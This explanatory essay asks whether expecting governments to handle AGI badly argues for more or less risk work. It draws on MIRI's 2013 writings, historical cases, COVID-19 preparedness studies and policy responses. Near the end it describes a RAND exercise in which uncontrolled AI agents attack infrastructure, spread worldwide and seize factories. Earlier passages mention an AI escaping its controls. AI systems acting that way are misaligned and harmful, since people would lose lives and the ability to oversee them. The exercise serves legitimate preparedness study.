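# How much effort AGI risk deserves if governments are expected to handle it badly

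## The question and the two opposing answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Some researchers fear that it could lead to catastrophe. Governments can make that less likely by regulating the companies that build AI, paying for safety research and negotiating limits with other states. Anyone who works on the danger privately, or funds those who do, therefore needs a view on how well governments will use these powers and what follows if they use them badly.

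In September 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, posed a two-part question at the start of *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* It asked how competently policy-makers are likely to deal with AGI when it arrives, and what that implies about how much work AGI risk deserves compared with other concerns. MIRI had asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to study how policy-makers dealt with past events that resembled the invention of AGI in some respects, such as the 2008 financial crisis. After a few cases, MIRI reported that it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Its published summary deals almost entirely with the first part of the question and does not settle how much effort AGI risk deserves.

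The question mattered in practice to MIRI, whose mission was to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a good effect on the world. That mission needs its own organisation only if the world would not achieve this anyway. Earlier in 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, had asked whether to trust "elites", the people who make the large decisions in government and business. He wanted to know whether they would steer the creation of human-level AI well enough without the special efforts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary.

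*Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013), part of a sister project, responds to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had asked how anyone could act on worries about unfriendly AI when people knew so little about AI at all. Aaronson was asking whether useful work is possible, while the question about policy-makers is whether anyone needs to do it.

### The argument for hope

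Muehlhauser wrote down a three-step case for leaving AGI to the elites, but did not endorse it. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, and added that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details either.

1. *Visible signals will come before AGI.* New ideas in AI usually take years of tweaking before they pay off, and performance in vision, speech and games has mostly climbed along smooth curves. Tests on which machines match humans shape public perception, and such results should arrive faster as AGI approaches.
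2. *Elites who see the signals will take safety measures.* They acted on the risk from asteroids and spend heavily on climate change. With AGI their selfish interests also point the right way, more so than with climate change, since a catastrophe would reach them and their own people.
3. *The measures will suffice.* Leaders can find the best experts by simple rules of thumb, such as looking for Nobel prizes. Early AI systems may help to solve the safety problems of later ones, and arms races between states are not insurmountable.

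Muehlhauser called this argument rough and noted that it was not deductively valid as it stood. He had doubts about each step. He put the chance that AGI arrives without visible signals at more than 10%. He wrote that elites often fail to act even with plenty of warning, and he thought the safety measures they did take would probably fall short.

There is a gap between the first two steps, because a clear signal can still leave open what to do about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policy-makers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed.

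In his follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser answered the question of trust with "probably not". He collected opinions from people he knew or had read, and warned that they did not represent any particular group. Much of the disagreement was about incentives. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, observed that some people would have benefited if Germany had won the war with the atomic bomb, whereas nobody benefits if AI kills everyone, so all sides have a reason to solve the problem together. The economist James Miller saw a prisoners' dilemma instead. In his example, the United States and China can each build superhuman AI slowly or quickly, and building it quickly raises the chance of destroying the world. The United States may hurry to win if China goes slowly, or to avoid losing if China hurries. The two views can both hold, because everyone can stand to lose from a catastrophe while each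 party still gains from going a little faster than its rival.

The contributors also differed over how gradually the danger would grow. Paul Christiano, another optimist, expected people to get practice, because each problem of controlling AI would follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected mainstream elites to scramble at the last minute, probably too late to matter. Sinick, whom MIRI chose to examine the historical record, was among the optimists, partly because the world has built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and used two.

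### What people fear, and what they do about it

In 2013, when AGI was a rather vague idea, MIRI's *What is AGI?* tied it to the ability to achieve goals efficiently across many domains and to transfer learning from one domain to another. A collection of the best specialised programs would not qualify, since it would be superhuman at a few tasks and hopeless at most. The article listed four possible tests, roughly in order of difficulty: convince half of the judges in a half-hour conversation that it is human, make coffee in an unfamiliar house, earn a university degree, and do economically important jobs. Muehlhauser leaned towards the last, which came from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and is the closest of the four to the definition of AGI given above. He thought AGI was still several decades away.

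The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the dangers of AI into malicious use (cyberattacks, or help with biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. The malfunctions include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Using evidence published before December 2025, the experts judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. MIRI was concerned with the most extreme outcomes, global disasters up to human extinction.

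Direct risk work is what researchers, donors and campaigners do to lower the chance of such a catastrophe, as distinct from what governments do unprompted. It includes research on how to keep AI systems under control, tests for dangerous abilities, and campaigns for laws. Few people did this work in 2013, but it is now well funded. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the large American funder, formerly known as Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The head of that programme gave reasons for the hurry that were close to MIRI's, saying that highly capable AI may come soon and "the world isn't ready for it".

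Work on AGI risk competes with other causes for the same money. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It also funds work against pandemics and for the welfare of farm animals. In at least part of this field, people are scarcer than money. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI programme named staff time as the main limit on the programme's growth. An experienced grantmaker or gifted mathematician who works on AGI has less time for other problems, such as malaria.

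### Marginal value and how to compare causes

A donor with a million dollars to give, or a graduate choosing a career, can add only a little to what others already do. They therefore need to consider *marginal value*, the good done by the next unit of money or labour, rather than the total size of a problem. The next dollar can do little good even on an enormous problem if others have already funded everything that works.

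Many donors in this field estimate marginal value with a test that has three parts, importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the test into a product. (80,000 Hours is a charity that gives career advice; it calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".)

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

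The first factor is importance, which grows with the good that a full solution would do. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours estimates by asking what share of the problem doubling the direct effort would solve. The third is neglectedness, which is high when little money goes to the problem now, because an extra dollar is then a larger proportional increase. Uncertain outcomes count at their expected value, so a project with a 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as one certain to solve a tenth of it.

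Take two invented problems, and suppose for simplicity that a small increase in spending has its proportional share of the effect of a doubling.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by a full solution | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Current yearly spending | $100 million | $5 million |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 10% | 10% |
| Increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 1% | 20% |
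| Share solved by the extra $1 million | 0.1% | 2% |
| Lives saved by the extra $1 million | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Problem A is ten times as large as problem B, yet the extra million does twice as much good on B. Now suppose that governments handle A worse than anyone had assumed, so that twice as many lives are at stake. The extra million then saves 2,000 lives on A, the same as on B. But if bad government also halves the share of A that a doubling of private effort can solve, from 10% to 5%, the extra million saves only 1,000 lives on A, and the donor should prefer B as before.

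80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons. It gives ageing as a doubtful case, because few institutes work on its causes, but this is partly because many scientists think it very hard to solve. It suggests asking, among other questions, whether there is reason to expect that government will *not* solve the problem. It also expects diminishing returns, most likely logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same amount of the problem.

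Funders do not give the three factors equal weight. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that over a decade the organisation has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to judge in advance. It gives tuberculosis as an example of neglect, since cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths but gets roughly a hundred times as much research money, or about twelve times as much per death.

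### The two arguments

Suppose Muehlhauser is right to be pessimistic, and governments will probably handle AGI badly. They may overlook the danger, lack the will to reduce it, pass measures that do not work, or fail to agree with one another. People have drawn opposite conclusions about how much direct risk work to do.

**For more effort**

1. *Bad government raises the risk.* Competent governments would remove part of the danger unprompted. If they do not, the baseline risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if nobody adds any further direct work, is higher.
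2. *A higher risk leaves more to gain.* Where the baseline risk is 2%, no amount of work can take off more than two percentage points. Where it is 40%, there is far more to remove.
3. *Bad government leaves useful work undone.* A competent state would already have paid for the cheapest and most effective measures. An incompetent one leaves them to whoever comes next, so the next dollar or year of work buys more.

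Therefore people who expect governments to fail should put more into AGI risk.

**For less effort**

1. *Direct work needs governments to apply it.* A safety standard lowers the risk only if somebody with authority enforces it, and a plan for a treaty only if states sign and keep the treaty. Governments that handle AGI badly will ignore such work or spoil it.
2. *A nearly hopeless case repays little.* If many things must go right and most of them will go wrong, then putting one of them right hardly changes the outcome.
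3. *Survival under bad government may not last.* A world that gets through the arrival of AGI by luck or private effort still has the same governments when the next danger comes. The future that the work saves may be short, and so worth less.

Therefore people who expect governments to fail should put less into AGI risk and more into something else.

One person can hold premises from both lists. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript of an October 2013 discussion between MIRI and several of its critics. In it, Yudkowsky observed that "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own" and concluded that MIRI should "just go do it". Muehlhauser said that one of his reasons for starting technical work was that no one else would. Both remarks support the case for more effort. Yet Yudkowsky also said he had never had much hope that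 MIRI could show its results to some random AGI project about to destroy the world and have the project use them to make its AI safe. He was talking about developers, not governments, but his worry resembles the first premise for less effort, that good work achieves nothing if those in charge cannot or will not use it. His solution was to rely on a project that had taken safety seriously from the start.

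In terms of the test, the case for more effort is that bad government makes AGI risk more important and more neglected. The case for less is that bad government makes the risk less tractable and, through the premise about survival, less important. So the two sides can agree on every fact about governments and still disagree about effort. Expecting good government can also support less effort. If the argument for hope is sound, direct risk work deserves less effort because the world can do without it, while a pessimist about governments would give the opposite reason for the same advice.

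MIRI asked about effort on AGI risk *rather than other concerns*, which calls for a comparison, because governments may handle the other concerns badly too. Both arguments apply to those concerns. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger (2026), in a summary of his *2025 Letter from the CEO*, listed governments' retreat from development aid among the reasons his organisation was finding more good things to fund. This applies the premise about undone work to global poverty. Lead poisoning illustrates the premise about dependence. According to Coefficient Giving, local authorities in Bangladesh acted after researchers found high levels of lead in turmeric there in 2019, and a later study found that lead in people's blood had fallen by roughly 30%. Had the authorities done nothing, the research might have changed little. A general belief that governments are incompetent is therefore a reason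 to shift effort towards or away from AGI risk only if governments do worse on AGI than on other problems, or if their failures change the value of direct work more in one cause than in another.

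## What policy-maker competence means and what past risks show about it

Policy-maker competence means noticing a risk, wanting to reduce it, carrying out measures that work, and coordinating with other states. A government can do one of these well and the rest badly, and the kind of failure matters for AGI.

### Four parts of competence

For a government to notice a risk, one alert official is not enough; the people with the power to act must also take it seriously. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Brooksley Born, who had headed an American financial regulator, warned about excessive borrowing. According to MIRI, Lawrence Summers and other senior figures ignored her.

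A government can also notice a risk but not care much about reducing it. By 2001, governments knew there was a strong scientific consensus that greenhouse gases were warming the planet. But most of the harm will fall on poor people in poor countries, so leaders elsewhere have less incentive to prevent it.

Even a government that sees a danger and wants to stop it may choose ineffective measures or carry out good ones badly. The United States had laboratories, money and expertise when COVID-19 arrived, but Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* that its states followed different strategies, early rules delayed testing, and officials gave mixed messages.

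Some governments manage the first three parts without the fourth. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) count New Zealand, Taiwan and Singapore among five places that set out to eliminate the virus at home. These places could do so without a worldwide agreement because they controlled who crossed their borders. Border controls would be little help against an AI system that escaped human control in another country, so a state that did everything right at home would still depend on what other states did.

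If a good outcome needs all four parts, its probability is a product:

P(good handling) = P(notice) × P(want) × P(carry out) × P(coordinate)

Each factor is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. In an invented example, one set of governments has a 75% chance at each of the four steps, which gives 32% overall. A second set has a 90% chance at three steps and 30% at coordination, which gives 22%. Both average 75% per step, but the second does worse because its overall chance can't exceed its 30% chance at coordination.

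The formula can make the outlook seem too bleak, though. Governments that notice a risk late can make up for it by acting fast. One harmful incident might create both the awareness and the will to act. A single leading state might be able to do enough without a treaty. A forecaster can also make the result as low as they like by splitting the task into more steps, each slightly less than certain.

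### Competence and aims

A government may also use its competence to make AGI arrive sooner. The Manhattan Project was a very capable government programme that built the first atomic bombs, and its purpose was to get them before the enemy did. A state able to enforce limits on AI companies would also have much of what it needs to fund a crash programme.

The economist James Miller describes a race between the United States and China in which the problem is leaders' aims more than their ability. In the passage that *Elites and AI* reproduces, he argues that the first country to build an obedient superhuman AI could immediately shut down its rivals' projects. The prize is so large that each side might hurry even if its leaders understood that haste could destroy the world. In that case, better information would not stop them.

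Miller saw a similar problem in private investment and explained it with a horse race. A gambler thinks a horse is too unlikely to win to be worth a bet, despite the good payout. Then he reads in the small print that the world will end if the horse loses. Now he should stake everything on it, because "the bet will either pay off or become irrelevant". Similarly, if a dangerous AI project destroys the world, an investor's money would have been worthless anyway, so the investor can ignore that outcome when comparing returns. Investors therefore leave out of their calculations a danger that ought to deter them. The argument assumes that one investor's money hardly changes whether the disaster happens, and that the investor cares only about returns. Another economist, Robin Hanson, called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, though he did not explain why.

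Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who was generally gloomy about new technology, pointed to at least one encouraging precedent: the United States gave up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do so. It had realised that such weapons take great effort to develop but are then easy to copy, so hostile states or terrorists could end up with them. Its leaders gave up an advantage that they did not expect to keep. Miller's race to AGI rests on the opposite assumption, that whoever gets there first keeps the lead. If governments came to believe that rivals would soon steal AGI or that nobody could control it, their selfish interest would be closer to what it was with biological weapons.

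Incompetence is therefore not always bad. If a government wants to win a race to AGI but organises its effort poorly, that may leave more time to reduce the risk. So the claim that governments will handle AGI badly could mean that they will try to make it safe and fail, or that they will succeed in speeding it up. Direct risk work would face quite different problems in the two cases.

### What the optimists and pessimists expected

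The four parts help make sense of the opinions that Muehlhauser collected in 2013. Jonah Sinick was hopeful mostly about noticing the danger and wanting to prevent it. He argued that an AI catastrophe would kill people alive today, so even people who don't care about the distant future have a reason to prevent it. He also thought that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and that information about the dangers of AI was becoming easier to find.

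Sinick also expected people to check for risks more carefully than they had in the past. He cited the worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which he believed the Manhattan Project had dismissed without much double-checking. Readers of *Elites and AI* objected to this example. One reader replied that the physicists had done calculations before the first test and that a formal report followed in August 1946.

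Paul Christiano's optimism rested more on there being measures that work. He expected signs of human-level AI to appear some time before it arrived, perhaps years, and governments to grow more concerned as they did. He was hopeful mainly because companies would have an economic reason to work on safety. As long as AI systems are hard to control, their owners gain about as much from better control as from more capable systems, and the worse the control, the more they gain from fixing it. Businesses would therefore pay for much of the safety work in the ordinary course of trade, with each problem a little harder than the last. Christiano also described ways this could go wrong.

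Wei Dai's scenario also begins with steady progress in both safety and ability, but he thought it was probably only a matter of time until some AI crossed a threshold of intelligence and escaped its controls. If there is such a threshold, success with weaker systems is little evidence of safety in stronger ones, and the practice Christiano was counting on could even make people overconfident. Governments might then notice the danger and want to reduce it, but start too late. Miller was pessimistic about coordination, as the race he described shows.

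These four people disagreed about AI at least as much as about governments. Ordinary officials who learn from mistakes may be good enough if danger grows gradually, but even very good ones could fail if it comes suddenly. None of the four offered a systematic record of how governments had behaved, and MIRI's historical study was an attempt to start one.

### Six features and five cases

MIRI and Sinick first worked out what would make a past case informative. They listed six features of AGI:

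1. It may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world may have very little experience with it when that happens.
3. A good outcome may require states to solve a difficult problem of global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit people everywhere.

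The more of these features a past case has, the more we should learn from it about how governments will treat AGI. MIRI went through the whole list for the financial crisis and smallpox. For climate change it discussed mainly the last two features, and for the Cuban missile crisis mainly the fifth. The other entries below are rougher judgements based on the general history of each case.

| Feature | 2008 financial crisis | Climate change | Smallpox | Ozone layer | Cuban missile crisis |
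|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable timing | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Little experience | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Global coordination | National only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two superpowers |
| Long preparation | Unclear | Yes | Mostly done already | Partly | Unclear |
| Personal incentive | Weak | Weak | Savings for states | Moderate | Very strong |
| Global stakes | Smaller | Smaller | Yes | Yes | Yes |

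Sinick looked hardest at the financial crisis, relying on *After the Music Stopped* by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Blinder blames, among other things, a bubble in house prices, heavy borrowing, lax regulation and pay schemes that rewarded bankers for taking huge gambles. Sinick noted that the crash hurt a very broad range of people, apparently including many of those in power, yet those in power failed to foresee and prevent it. He thought two of the reasons for this failure could apply to AGI. Key figures were overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, and no existing agency was responsible for some of the risks, so everyone could treat them as somebody else's job.

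Sinick qualified the second point. Officials who think AI is very likely to kill them will act even if it is nobody's job, while those who think the danger is real but small may leave it to others. So how much risk leaders perceive could matter as much as whether they perceive any. He concluded that the crisis was "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI risk successfully.

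He learned less from climate change because its expected damage seemed very small beside that of an AGI catastrophe, particularly the damage to policy-makers themselves. In one estimate that MIRI cites, warming causes only 13% of the deaths from hunger, malaria and extreme weather up to 2085. Leaders' slow response to a danger that mostly threatens other people is weak evidence of how they would respond to one that threatens their own lives.

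Smallpox is the clearest success of the five. It killed about two million people in 1966, and a global campaign had eradicated it by 1979. Rich countries already free of the disease also gained because they could stop routine vaccination, which cost the United States alone about $100 million in 1968. But smallpox was thousands of years old, several countries had already eliminated it, and most of the preparatory effort came before the campaign began. MIRI judged it only somewhat analogous to AGI.

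The response to ozone depletion may be a better example of success. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Sinick thought this might be a case of policy-makers "solving a global risk with surprising swiftness", though people dispute whether they were quick enough. He had summarised only the first 100 pages of one book on the subject, and MIRI said it needed to study the case more before offering even initial thoughts.

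The later history supports the hopeful reading. States agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFCs, in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But agreement was easier because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which reduced the advantage of staying out. A small number of companies also lead AGI development, but nobody can offer them a harmless substitute that does the same job, and a state may think being ahead is itself worth having.

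Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had strong personal reasons to avoid disaster, but Sinick still found many poor decisions before and during the crisis. He argued that even if the chance of all-out nuclear war was only about 1%, the stakes were so high that this counts as evidence against elites handling AI well. Three months before MIRI published this argument, Muehlhauser's collection had quoted Sinick taking comfort from how few nuclear weapons had been used. There he judged leaders by the result, but on Cuba he judged them by how much danger they accepted. The second standard seems better for a technology that might allow no second attempt.

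MIRI described the research on Cuba and the ozone layer as very shallow, and Sinick's conclusion about Cuba as a guess. The work on the financial crisis relied on a single book. Five cases studied like this can suggest questions to ask about AGI, but they are not enough to estimate how often governments fail.

### How famous failures bias the sample

In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Muehlhauser (2013) explained his concern by naming the financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War as issues that elites had failed to handle wisely. People tend to choose cases like these because they went badly and everyone heard about them. Disasters that an agency prevented are harder to recall because there is often no event to remember.

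People can greatly overestimate how often governments fail if they remember failures better than successes. Suppose governments have faced 100 serious risks and handled 80 of them well, and people remember 90% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. They will remember 18 failures and 8 successes, and may conclude that governments fail about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Anybody can name five famous failures whether governments fail at a fifth of such tasks or at most of them, so being able to name them is weak evidence about how governments will handle AGI.

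Another bias makes the record look too good. People can look back only on dangers that somebody survived, so no list of past cases will ever include human extinction. This may make past nuclear risk look lower than it was.

People who agree on the cases can still disagree about which ones count as failures. Muehlhauser listed climate change among the failures, but in the same post he wrote down an argument for hope in which the large resources spent on it are a sign that elites respond to danger. Both descriptions are accurate, since the response by governments is a failure compared with what was needed but not compared with doing nothing.

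MIRI chose its cases by their features, which improves on choosing them by how they ended, but it drew the candidates from events its staff had already heard of. A better test would take all governments facing the same danger and compare the results with predictions written down beforehand.

### COVID-19 as a test of prediction

MIRI listed pandemics as a case for later study, and COVID-19 comes close to a test of how well governments handle them, because almost every country faced the same virus within months. Shortly before, in October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit had published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, among other things. The United States came first with 83.5 and the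 United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was about 40.

Early in the pandemic, countries with better places in the Global Health Security Index tended to do worse. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th, while New Zealand, which the index had placed 35th in the world, came first. The rank correlation between countries' places in the index and in this ranking was −0.41, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) reports a weak correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores and their deaths per million, meaning that countries with higher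 scores tended to have more deaths.

These comparisons had serious flaws. Abbey and colleagues' data gave New Zealand a recovery rate of 124% and the United Kingdom one of 0.45%, and recoveries made up a quarter of each country's result. May 2020 was also very early in the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom for longer. At first, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. Judging these governments in the first few months would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from judging them a year later.

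Two other problems affected global comparisons. Countries with good laboratories and records count more of their COVID-19 deaths, so they look worse than countries that miss them. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* supports this explanation, since better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more fully. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and the virus was far more dangerous to old people.

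Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both in 183 countries. To account for under-reporting, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. To adjust for age, they calculated how many people each country would have lost if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate, then divided the country's excess deaths by that number. A ratio of 2 means that a country had twice as many excess deaths as American rates would imply for a population with its age structure.

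Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths. This relationship held after adjusting for national income. Each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37), against a worldwide average ratio of 1.79.

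That result depends heavily on which death estimates are used. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. That connection is a reason to want confirmation from others, though it does not make the analysis wrong.

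The independent evidence is mixed. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, had already adjusted for age and under-reporting in 177 countries, also with IHME data, and found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and outcomes. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those died, and adjusted for more background conditions, such as body weight and season. However, Boyd, Baker and Wilson (2024), in *Global Health Security Index Scores are associated with Covid-19 Pandemic Health*, found a fairly strong link between higher scores and lower excess mortality (a correlation of −0.53), but only in non-island countries.

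Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile some of this in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Among 59 countries, mostly well-off ones with complete death records, those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but not in the three years after. The link weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. A high score may therefore mainly indicate that a country is rich and well run.

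The index's components support the same conclusion. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, the measure of general government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio, stronger than that of the whole index. The correlation for emergency response operations, which sound much more relevant to a pandemic, was −0.03. Bollyky and colleagues found that trust in government, trust between people and low corruption were all associated with fewer infections. The United States ranked first overall in the 2019 index because of its technical capacities, but only 19th on "risk environment", the category that includes government effectiveness and public confidence. Among the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues compared, it had only the 41st-lowest death ratio.

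Governments' goals also mattered. Boyd and colleagues classify Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan as having chosen elimination. In 2020 and 2021, these five averaged 2.1 *fewer* deaths per 100,000 people than expected, after adjusting for age, while everywhere else averaged 166.5 more. Strategy cannot explain the whole gap, because four of the five are islands, and islands in general did much better. The comparison also ends a year before China gave up its policy and the virus spread through the country. Still, no one could have predicted from a capacity score which governments would attempt elimination.

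Defenders of the index can fairly say that critics expected too much of it. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, object that most of the critical studies used crude measures, such as total deaths at one fixed date. According to *Explaining covid-19 performance*, an article in the *BMJ*, the index also correctly predicted that the world in general was poorly prepared, though not how individual countries would do.

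### How confident a forecast about AGI can be

These results suggest that forecasting how well governments will handle AGI will be difficult. The experts behind the index had much better evidence than anyone has for AGI. They knew about past epidemics, could use published information about each country's hospitals and laboratories, and had 195 countries to compare. Yet even with the most favourable death estimates, a correlation of −0.39 means that their scores account for only about 15% of the variation between countries. Nobody has seen a government deal with AGI, and MIRI's first two features, unpredictable timing and lack of experience, make forecasting even harder.

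General pessimism is of limited use here, even though the index's pessimism about the world as a whole was right. A pandemic involves every country, but a few states, above all the United States and China, have most of the influence over how AGI is built. With so few countries that matter, errors about individual ones do not average out, and the index was badly wrong about the country it ranked first.

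Competence can also change during an emergency. According to the GHS Index website, countries built capacity "on the fly" during the pandemic, despite lacking it at the start. Whether they could do the same with AGI depends on how much time they get. Governments that begin badly could improve in Christiano's gradual scenario, but would have little chance to in Wei Dai's.

The historical cases give some reason to worry, and the COVID-19 studies suggest looking at a government's general quality and aims as well as its plans. Neither justifies near-certainty in either direction. Estimates of 40% and 60% for the chance that governments will handle AGI badly can both be defended. An estimate of 95% needs an argument about AGI itself, such as Miller's race or Wei Dai's threshold, because the record of governments doesn't support a figure that high.

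## How governments have handled advanced AI so far

Several governments have had to deal with increasingly capable AI systems, though none has faced AGI. Their response to these systems is more direct evidence of how they would handle AGI than their record on pandemics or banks. By December 2026 governments had become more aware of the danger, but much of what they had done about it was voluntary, delayed or still under discussion.

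### What American politicians have noticed

At the start of 2026, few members of the US Congress had publicly taken AGI seriously. *What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026) used one AI model to search the web for every member's statements about AI and a second to score how seriously members took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. Interest in AGI did not follow party lines. Worry about existential risk differed by party only at the extremes, and both parties focused heavily on China.

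The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. Some may have had no views, and the AI model may have missed what others said. The writer calls the results subjective and noisy. A politician who privately fears AGI may also keep quiet because the fear sounds strange. So the study is decent evidence that AGI was not yet a normal subject in Congress, but weak evidence about how many members understood it.

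*Difficulties of Eschatological policy making* (Noosphere89, 2025) excerpts an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, tries to explain why such warnings are hard to use. Clark imagines a senior policy-maker who is already worrying about a land war in Europe, rising prices, a possible US-China collision, and seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young researcher announces that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless the policy-maker deals with it now. The government can't easily control most of the important companies and infrastructure.

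A policy-maker who believes the researcher and acts will get little credit for preventing a catastrophe, because most people never knew it was possible and most of those who did never expected it. The experts who asked for the measures will call them the bare minimum and ask for more. In Clark's story, then, officials may fail to notice the risk, and even those who are convinced of it have weak career reasons to reduce it.

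Clark's essay is an illustration, written by someone whose company governments may regulate, and it leaves out how quickly opinion can change. In the comments below the excerpt, Seth Herd pointed out that staying at home to avoid COVID-19 went from sounding crazy to being the consensus in about two weeks. Noosphere89 expected job losses to cause a similar shift with AI, and thought their speed would matter. Governments might respond strongly if AI replaced workers throughout the economy within about a year. If it took five to ten years, the first losses would fall mostly on Democratic voters while Republican voters gained for a while, and the parties might split over regulation.

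By late 2026 there were signs that the tone was changing. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans might lose control of superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared it and wrote that Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading AI companies, urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. She was one of 535 members of Congress, and her party did not control the White House. But the young researcher in Clark's story had to persuade politicians alone, whereas by then senior people at AI companies were making the same case in public.

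### What officials did in a simulated crisis

Statements to the press reveal little about what officials would do in an emergency. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied this with role-playing exercises called "Day After AGI". Each one simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours on an invented crisis, which gets worse halfway through, and recommend what the president should do.

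*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of people with government careers.

The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were behind the attack and that nobody was controlling them. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did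 not communicate, and nobody knew their motives.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they thought they would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first days could ruin the right response later.

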